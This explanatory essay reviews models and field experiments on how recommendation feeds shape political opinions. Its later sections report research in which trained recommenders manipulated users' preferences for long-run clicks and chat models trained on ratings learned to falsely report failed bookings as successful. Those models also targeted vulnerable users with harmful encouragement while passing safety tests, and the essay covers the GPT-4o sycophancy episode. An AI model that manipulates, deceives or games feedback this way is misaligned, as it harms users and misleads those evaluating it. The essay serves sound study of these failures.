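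Other examples in the paper fail in less obvious ways. In one, a best policy exists, but the user's opinion on one of two topics still grows without limit. In another, the recommender keeps showing the user an exaggerated version of her own opinions, which also grow without limit, at a net cost of exactly zero. Real opinions can't grow forever, so these results are best read as warnings about the objective, not as forecasts.

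In a follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) build recommenders that satisfy the condition for 20 simulated users with opinions on three topics. The engagement weight is only 0.6, below the limit, which given their other weights also happens to be about 2.9. One recommender uses information about all users to choose each recommendation. Two others use only information about the user's own group and the groups directly connected to it, and they bring opinions to the same final state by slightly different routes. All three designs assume the recommender knows everyone's opinions, anchors and social ties.

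### What clicks and averages miss

Platforms are far from meeting that assumption. Under Rossi's click rule, a reader at +0.30 clicks on 65% of articles at +1. After showing her 60 such articles, a recommender given the rule could estimate her opinion with a standard error of about 0.12. If it showed her mild articles at +0.2 instead, she would click on 53%, and the standard error would rise to about 0.64 on a scale that runs only from −1 to +1. Matching the earlier precision would take about 27 times as many articles. Clicks on perfectly neutral articles would give no information, because everyone clicks on half of them regardless of opinion. Moderating the content therefore makes it harder for a recommender to estimate the opinions it is meant to moderate.

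Readers who prefer articles close to their own views cause a different problem. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' version of this rule, readers at 0 and +0.4 both click on 93% of articles at +0.2, so their clicks can't show whether their views are below or above the article's position.

Angry clicks are worse because they can reverse the direction of the correction. Suppose a reader at −0.8 clicks on 90% of articles at +1 because they infuriate her. A recommender that treats those clicks as agreement estimates her opinion at +0.8 and sends her negative articles to move her toward the middle. If they persuade her, she moves further from the middle. Training the recommender on stated opinions could correct its estimate, but only if she already clicked in anger during training and continues to do so on new subjects.

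Even a good measure can become less reliable once a controller optimizes for it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments rely on them for control. The polarization cost in the 15-user simulation is vulnerable to this problem. A population split evenly between −0.5 and +0.5 scores zero, the same as one in which everybody agrees at 0, while a population united at +0.9 scores 0.16 per person. The score might be adequate as a rough description of a society that nobody is steering, but a recommender that minimizes it could leave two opposed camps at ±0.5 and get a perfect score. The score also leaves out how much the camps dislike each other, known as affective polarization, which the reranking experiment on X in the next section measured by asking people.

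Population averages can hide individual changes even when the overall distribution of opinions moves. In one simulation by Lanzetti and colleagues, 5,000 users start with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the recommender draws its articles from a range centred on 0. Most users, and the population as a whole, move toward the articles, but some users end up with higher opinions than they started with. An operator who wanted lower opinions and watched only the average would see steady progress. Mariano and Frasca's deviation term is calculated for each user and then summed, so moving one person by a full point adds as much to the term as moving a hundred people by a tenth of a point each.

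Better measurement would not settle what the target should be, and control theory covers only how to reach a target that has already been chosen. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* describes the weights in the cost function as the platform's "normative choices", and the position of zero is another such choice. If polarization and deviation are weighted equally and the other terms are ignored, the cost function is minimized by moving someone who would have settled at 0.8 to 0.4. Whether that is moderation or distortion depends on what zero stands for. On a scale from keeping slavery to abolishing it, the formula would score committed abolitionists and committed slaveholders as equally polarized, and the controller would pull both toward the middle.

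Singapore publishes its target speed ranges and announces fee changes in advance, so drivers can see the target and object to it. If a platform sets its weights in private, its users can't dispute the target because they don't know what it is.

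## What experiments on real feeds have found

Researchers can find out what a feed does to people without knowing its weights. They change the feed for randomly chosen users, leave it unchanged for others and compare the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the feed. Researchers have run such experiments on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X, sometimes with the company's help and sometimes with browser extensions that rearrange posts.

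### Switching the algorithm off

For several years, the best-known result was that changing the feed algorithm didn't change users' political attitudes. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment run during the 2020 US election. A sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users was moved to a reverse-chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual algorithm. Over three months, users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Yet they were no more or less polarized than the control group, on the issues or in their feelings about the other party, and they knew about as much about politics.

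A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced how much content people saw from sources that shared their politics. Participants engaged less with such content in total because they saw less of it, but they engaged with a larger share of what they did see. A recommender that learned from that higher rate would rank like-minded posts higher again, so outside an experiment this feedback might undo part of the change.

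The control group's algorithm changed during the study. Around the start of November 2020, Meta introduced 63 "break glass" changes to make untrustworthy news less visible, according to University College Dublin. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, showed that these emergency measures reduced misinformation in the control group, so for part of the study the comparison was with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* adds that stable political attitudes generally don't respond to short-term changes in a product, and that a chronological feed is a poor baseline for strong claims about what an algorithm does.

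Meta also took part in the research. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out that a later paper from the same project had 30 authors, 12 of them current or former Meta employees, and that every measurement ran through the company's own systems. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, but the project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission".

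Another difficulty is that the participants had already been using the algorithm. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* cautions that social media may have created polarization in the past even if changing the feed doesn't reduce it now. Testing that requires people who have not been using the algorithm.

### Switching the algorithm on

X had such users in 2023, because it let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's cooperation, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 1,206 the chronological one. About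 half of each group had to switch, so the study is two experiments, one that turns the algorithm on and one that turns it off.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Difference in points (95% interval) | Difference when switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
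| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. The intervals in the fourth column are wide, so each effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The evidence is firmer when Gauthier and colleagues combine all the questions on policy and current news into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). People changed their minds about a war and a set of prosecutions, but party identification and affective polarization did not move in either experiment. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and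 independents, though the sample is too small to be sure.

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts from news organizations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists made up 21.5% and 27.3%. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. Liberal posts were more common in both feeds, but their share differed less, at 32.0% and 33.0%.

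Users in the two starting groups had chosen their own feeds. Those who chose the chronological feed were somewhat older, more often white and college-educated, and used X more often. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics left the results much the same, but it cannot correct for unmeasured traits. For example, a person who likes to be in control might both choose a chronological feed and react differently to an algorithmic one.

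The smaller group makes the estimated effects of switching on imprecise, but the finding of no effect from switching off comes from a group three times as large. In that larger group, the combined index moved by +0.017 standard deviations, and the reported significance level implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. A full reversal would have been −0.12, well outside that interval.

The raw percentages also hint at how quickly the algorithm has its effect. Long-standing users of the algorithm who stayed on it scored 43.3% on Republican priorities, 23.4% on the Trump investigations and 41.0% on Zelensky. People who had switched to it seven weeks earlier scored 42.5%, 25.2% and 40.9%. The groups differ in other ways, so the similarity could be a coincidence, but it is also what one would see if most of the algorithm's effect came within weeks.

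### Why switching off reversed nothing

Rossi's model would have predicted a quick reversal. In the model, a reader's opinion settles at +0.60 in a mostly positive feed and moves back toward +0.15 if the feed switches to random articles. With β = 0.70, each article leaves 70% of the remaining gap, so only 3% is left after ten articles.

The model doesn't include a list of accounts that the reader follows. In the X experiment, people who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts keep appearing if the reader switches back to a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues checked participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm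 off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

Adding this to Rossi's model changes its prediction. Suppose that while the algorithm is on, the reader follows enough new accounts to make her chronological feed 70% positive instead of 50%. After the algorithm is turned off, the average position of her articles is 0.40, and her opinion settles at (0.045 + 0.15 × 0.40) / 0.30 = +0.35. Part of the algorithm's influence therefore remains, even though her prior belief pulls on her as strongly as before.

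The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 556 people from the chronological group let the researchers see whom they followed, so the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% amounts to about ten extra people following a conservative account. The researchers didn't randomize whom people followed, or turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. They inferred persistence from two different groups, one of which had used the algorithm for an unknown length of time.

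Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether offer some indirect support, since leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, leaving the platform during the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

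### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Recommendations can change what people watch without changing their opinions much. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each later video from four suggestions. A balanced system suggested two videos on each side of the issue, while a slanted one suggested three on the same side as the video just watched and one on the other. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total, and the average session lasted 23 minutes.

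Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos among those liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it among those conservatives chose by 12 points. They hardly affected people's policy views, which Liu and colleagues measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Most differences were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

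The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations lead viewers to increasingly extreme material. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed at the same level of extremity or became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on their views. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's own recommendations did not grow more extreme from one video to the next, and that the videos recommended after extreme ones tended to be slightly more moderate.

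These results weigh against weights much larger than the illustrative ones in Rossi's model, but they don't rule out smaller ones. A change of 6 to 12 percentage points in the videos people chose is a change of 0.12 to 0.24 in their average position. With Rossi's weights, four such videos would move an opinion by about 0.05 to 0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1, or 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. They would have missed the effect of an article or video with a tenth of the influence Rossi's weights give it, and people see far more than four, so such small effects could add up.

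Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that months or years of exposure could still radicalize people. Their site also did not personalize recommendations from a viewer's history, so they tested the effect of slanted recommendations but not the feedback loop in which a system learns from what each viewer watches.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Other experiments have targeted particular kinds of content. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reranked the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted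 as hostile, and these made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

Participants saw an unaltered feed for three days, and then the treatment ran for seven. One experiment, with 727 people, moved hostile posts far down the feed. The other, with 529, took hostile posts from other participants' feeds and added those that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group. A feed of 100 posts would normally contain about 11 hostile ones. The first treatment reduced that number to one, and the second raised it to 13.

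Participants rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals come close to zero, but the result is more convincing because the two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as predicted, and short surveys in the feed itself gave similar results (+3.24 and −2.56 degrees). In those surveys, anger and sadness also fell or rose by about four to five points out of 100, but the changes in emotion had disappeared by the final survey.

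Oddly, adding two posts per hundred had as large an effect as removing ten. Post for post, attacks on the other party may worsen feelings toward it more than the mix of attacks from both sides that the first treatment removed, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience on X, 74.2% said they had noticed no impact, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. This makes it less likely that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They had agreed to an experiment, but a platform could move hostile posts in the same way without its users noticing.

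The treatment had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, but the data can't establish that a platform could remove hostility without losing engagement. In the second experiment, the repost rate was 1.07% with extra hostile posts and 0.52% without them, and even this doubling was not statistically significant. A platform with millions of users could measure, and care about, a much smaller difference.

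The hostility result does not necessarily contradict Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's algorithm does not change affective polarization. Piccardi and colleagues changed one part of the feed, but switching between a chronological and an algorithmic feed changes many things together, including the amount of news and entertainment, and the effects of some of these changes could offset each other.

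### What engagement ranking promotes, and whether people want it

Their experiment makes it important to know whether ranking by engagement adds hostility to a feed. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected tweets from the feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they took the top ten tweets from the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed, mixed them, and asked the user about each one.

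Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 standard deviations) and more anger (0.47, or 0.75 among political tweets). Readers also said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side (0.17). Those feelings are immediate reactions to single tweets and could fade within minutes, so they don't contradict the finding that lasting attitudes didn't change on Facebook.

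Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection over all tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological selection for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm selected political tweets that drew engagement but that users said they valued less.

As an alternative, Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by what people say they want, made up of the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of the roughly twenty collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It removed attacks on the reader's own party and kept about as many attacks on the opposing one. Another version, which used hostility to break ties between equally rated tweets, avoided much of this problem. Both versions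 chose from only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked, so a platform with a larger pool might do better.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined how such a gap could sustain itself. They compared the values that 715 American X users said they held, such as tradition, caring and achievement, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the algorithm's choices among those posts correlated negatively with their values (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

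Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Under the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A user who argues with posts she dislikes could therefore be shown more of them. This is the angry-click problem from the models, and there is now some evidence for it from a real feed. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the engagement data come from 961 actions by 149 people over a single day, and nobody has yet tested the effect of changing the weight on replies.

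### Reranking for months

The longest of these experiments is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design feeds that reduce hostility between political groups. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankings against the platforms' own on 9,386 people. A browser extension altered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds between September 2024 and February 2025. Two of the rankings promoted posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added posts that defied political stereotypes, posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, or articles from a range of reliable news outlets.

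Averaged over all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler toward their own side, which not everyone would count as an improvement. Two rankings had significant effects when tested separately: the one that also demoted outrage (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044). All five estimated effects were in the same direction.

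Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees to two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States. This is correct, but it makes the effect sound larger than it is, because polarization has risen by only about 0.6 degrees a year. Support for political violence, empathy with the other side, news knowledge and well-being did not change significantly.

The changed rankings reduced the time participants spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased it on X by 0.32. X's existing algorithm evidently does not maximize time spent, so a change that reduces polarization need not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The drop was largest with added news and with posts that challenged stereotypes, so one of the two rankings that measurably reduced polarization was also among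 the least pleasant to use.

These estimates could be wrong in several ways. More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people dropped out at different rates under different rankings. The main result passed the usual 5% significance threshold, but it was one of ten primary outcomes. At that threshold, ten independent tests of treatments with no effect would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so the same rankings might have had a larger effect if applied everywhere.

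This study stands out for its duration, and its effects did not become dramatic with time. If a feed closed 0.5% of the remaining distance each day, as imagined earlier, and nothing pulled people back, it would close about 3% of the distance in a week and 39% in a hundred days. Months of reranking instead produced about as large a change as Piccardi and colleagues found in a week. The two studies used different rankings and somewhat different measures, so the comparison is loose, but it fits a model with an anchor better than one without. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured an equilibrium, since users typically take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform.

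### The missing loop

In most of these experiments, researchers fixed a rule, such as "three videos from the same side" or "hostile posts go to the bottom", and compared people some time later. This measures the rule's effect, but not whether a deviation grows or shrinks over many rounds of the feedback loop. Even when a platform's own recommender kept learning during the treatment, nobody measured those rounds separately.

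The X experiment comes closest, because X's real algorithm ran for seven weeks and could respond to each participant. But the content it promoted doesn't look like the result of a loop that gives people more of what they agree with. The conservative share of political posts rose from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents, and from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats. Democrats might have caused the increase in their feeds by replying angrily to conservative posts, as Epstein and colleagues' hypothesis would suggest. Or the algorithm might favour conservative posts for everybody, in which case the shift in opinion came from a push in one direction and had little to do with individual feedback.

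Experiments that change individual users' feeds also leave the rest of the platform unchanged. If one user's feed demotes outrage, journalists and politicians have no reason to write differently, and her friends keep sharing the same things. For this reason, Stray and colleagues expect larger effects from changing everyone's feed. Milli and colleagues point out that creators may already have learned to write for the engagement algorithm, so that even a chronological feed contains the kind of posts the algorithm rewards. Comparing the two feeds would then understate the algorithm's influence. All of this evidence comes from the United States, where people were already deeply divided, and in Davidson and Ye's simulations, populations that started out that way mostly did not become more polarized.

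Estimates of what a feed does over years therefore still come mainly from models. The experiments have found that feeds have some influence, at least on X, but over a few months it looks much smaller than in the models' more dramatic examples. To observe the loop itself, researchers could let the recommender keep learning from some randomly chosen users and freeze what it has learned about others, then survey both groups every few months for several years. If the loop reinforces itself, the groups' opinions should keep drifting apart, and if anchors dominate, the gap should level off. Researchers would again need the platform's permission, because only the platform could freeze its own model. A browser extension can only rearrange or add to what the platform sends.

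## Systems that learn to change their users

Nobody trained the feeds in those experiments to change anyone's opinions. But a company can train a system to collect as many clicks as possible over months. Some users click more than others, so the system scores higher if it can turn a reluctant user into an eager one. Training may teach it to do so even though no designer asked for it.

The worry that systems will learn to change their users combines three claims that need separate evidence: that an incentive to do so exists, that models learn to act on it in simulations, and that systems in public use do the same. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

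### Why a longer horizon changes what pays

Many recommenders choose whatever the user is most likely to click on next. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, can instead teach it to maximize its total reward over many steps. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 determines how much future rewards count, with a click *n* steps away weighted by the factor to the power *n*. At 0, only the immediate click counts, while at 0.999, a click thirty steps away still counts 0.97 as much as an immediate one.

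*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some user preferences are more valuable to a recommender system than others. More content may satisfy them, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with neutral ones.

Suppose a left-leaning user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and each right-wing article annoys her and multiplies her click rate on left-wing articles by 1.1. Showing her a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.30 expected clicks now but raises her left-wing click rate from 0.40 to 0.44. With 29 articles still to come, that increase is worth nothing to a system with a discount factor of 0, 0.16 clicks at 0.8 and 1.14 clicks at 0.999. The gain exceeds the loss only at 0.999, so only that system would annoy her deliberately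 to get more clicks later.

It would also do so more than once. Thirty left-wing articles in a row would get 12 clicks on average, while seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18 if her click rate can't rise above 75%. The designers asked for clicks in both cases and changed only how far ahead the system looks.

### User tampering

The user in this example, the 75% limit and the thirty articles come from a simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023). They call it user tampering when a recommender changes a user's opinions or preferences to increase its long-run reward. Their work is an early demonstration, dating from 2021.

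They begin with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the simplest version, the system has a record of past clicks, its next recommendation changes that record, and the change determines its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans use two students to show what this leaves out. Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable, the user's actual interests, which the system can't observe. Since what people read can change their interests, a recommendation can now lead to a reward in two ways:

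- recommendation → record of clicks → reward
- recommendation → user's interests → later record of clicks → later reward

Designers want the system to learn from its record of clicks. But that record also reflects any change in the user's interests, so the system can benefit from such a change even if it has no internal model of those interests.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if a system can increase its expected reward by affecting the user's interests. They say the system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on interests.

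The definition doesn't require intent. Whether manipulation requires it is discussed below. The definition also covers changes that people welcome. For example, a music service would be exploiting user tampering if it learned to play some jazz because its listeners came to love it and then listened for longer.

In the simulation, five users ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing are each shown thirty articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Articles from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles. The recommender uses Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation and updates the estimate with each result. Its only inputs are the number of articles it has shown from each source and the number of those the user has clicked on. Its discount factor is 0.999, so it gives later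 rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones.

For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, the recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, and their reactions revealed what type of user they were. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrist users' preferences didn't change in response to anything it showed, and it gave them articles they already liked. The same pattern appeared with users it hadn't been trained on.

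The simulation shows that a standard learning method can find such a strategy if one exists, but it can't show that one exists for real people, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users. They based the effect on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, but acknowledge that they greatly simplified it.

They also tried a cruder recommender that chose the first ten articles at random and then kept to the source with the best results. It earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this troubling because training kept arriving at the harmful policy when a safer one would have done about as well. The comparison is imperfect, though, because about a third of the cruder recommender's first ten articles also come from the opposing side, so it polarizes partisan users by accident and then benefits from it.

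### Looking only one step ahead

One possible remedy is to train recommenders only for the next click. In a simulation, Carroll and colleagues compared this with training for long-run engagement. The recommender trained for long-run engagement drove users' preferences toward a single point. The one trained for the next choice pushed them the same way, but less strongly, and scored better on the paper's measure of unwanted shifts. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction. A system that looks one step ahead can therefore still change people as a side effect, as Rossi's recommender did, but its training doesn't reward giving up a click today in order to change them.

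Even shortening the learner's horizon can fail to stop it from changing its users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the score, *revealed* if the learner would pick up that behaviour with enough training, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. A designer who shortens the horizon leaves the incentive present and hopes it will not be revealed.

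Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which cooperating subtracts half a point from the current round's score and adds a full point to the next round's. A learner that counts only the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each one still counted only the current round, but those that had cooperated in the previous round were now scoring higher, so the replacement step copied them.

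Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which readers grow more interested in whatever topic appears at the top, and use the service less if they dislike that topic. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and made readers' interests drift faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, which is another way a system can end up with more predictable users. As a remedy, Krueger's team moved learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the game but not in the news recommender.

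Companies make a similar selection when they run several versions of a product and keep the one with the best figures a few weeks later. They can end up choosing a version that has changed its users in profitable ways, even if none of the versions plans ahead. If this extrapolation from a toy model holds, a short training horizon doesn't remove the incentive to change users from the process as a whole.

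### Chatbots trained on approval

A chat assistant can influence people more directly than a feed, because it gives advice and answers objections. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). After each round of ratings, the researchers trained the model again and collected new conversations.

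| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approves of support for it | To encourage the user |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on an action | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
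| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

The original model had behaved well in most of these situations, and the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Training other models of up to 27 billion parameters produced similar results.

Only the setting where the model advises users on an action closely resembles user tampering. Users who went ahead with the action had a good experience and rated the model's later replies more highly, so the model could raise its later ratings by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. In the therapy and political settings, users already had their wishes and opinions, and the model learned to endorse them.

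The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so they don't test the effect of a long horizon. Harmful behaviour did not clearly increase in exploratory runs of up to ten steps, but Williams and colleagues think unstable training may explain this.

Most people would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom were "gameable", meaning that they gave high ratings to harmful replies. Even when gameable users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. The background information described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers removed the mention of gullibility.

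A made-up example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose gameable users approve of 90% of encouraging replies and 20% of sensible ones, while everyone else approves of 10% of encouraging replies and 80% of sensible ones. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everybody sensible advice gets 78.8% approval, and giving everybody encouragement gets 11.6%. Giving each group what it likes gets 80.2%. That is only 1.4 percentage points better than sensible advice for everybody, but the ratings contain no penalty for it.

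Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. If 2% of users are gameable, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no gameable user. The model trained with that share of gameable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of mitigation:

- **More safety training.** They mixed standard safety data into each round, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
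- **Filtering.** They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the model learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. This may not be why it gave those replies, because a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer.

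Paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) nevertheless argues for learning from individual users, because a model trained on average preferences suits few people well and neglects minorities. Gârbacea accepts that personalization risks manipulation but considers the risk manageable if the same safety limits apply to everyone. The 2024 results cast some doubt on this, since extra safety training did little to protect the simulated users who rewarded harmful replies.

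### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had trouble using real users' ratings in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

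The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally showed good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy yet and decided to rely on the users' reactions. User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to launch it.

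This was the company's own early diagnosis of several changes made at once, and its account doesn't include an experiment that separates their effects. The account is good evidence that training on approval can make a deployed assistant more agreeable than its makers want, but it isn't evidence that the model had learned to change its users or single out vulnerable ones, because flattery can earn a thumbs-up from people without changing them.

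In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That could help, since people asked a month later whether advice served them well have had time to regret it. But it could also make things worse, because a system trained to maximize satisfaction over that month could succeed by changing what satisfies them, which is the incentive Carroll and colleagues describe.

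### Moving beliefs on instruction

There is more direct evidence that an assistant can shift people's beliefs when someone tells it to. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain talk with GPT-4o for five to ten turns about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Before and after, participants used a 0-to-100 scale to rate a related statement, such as the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

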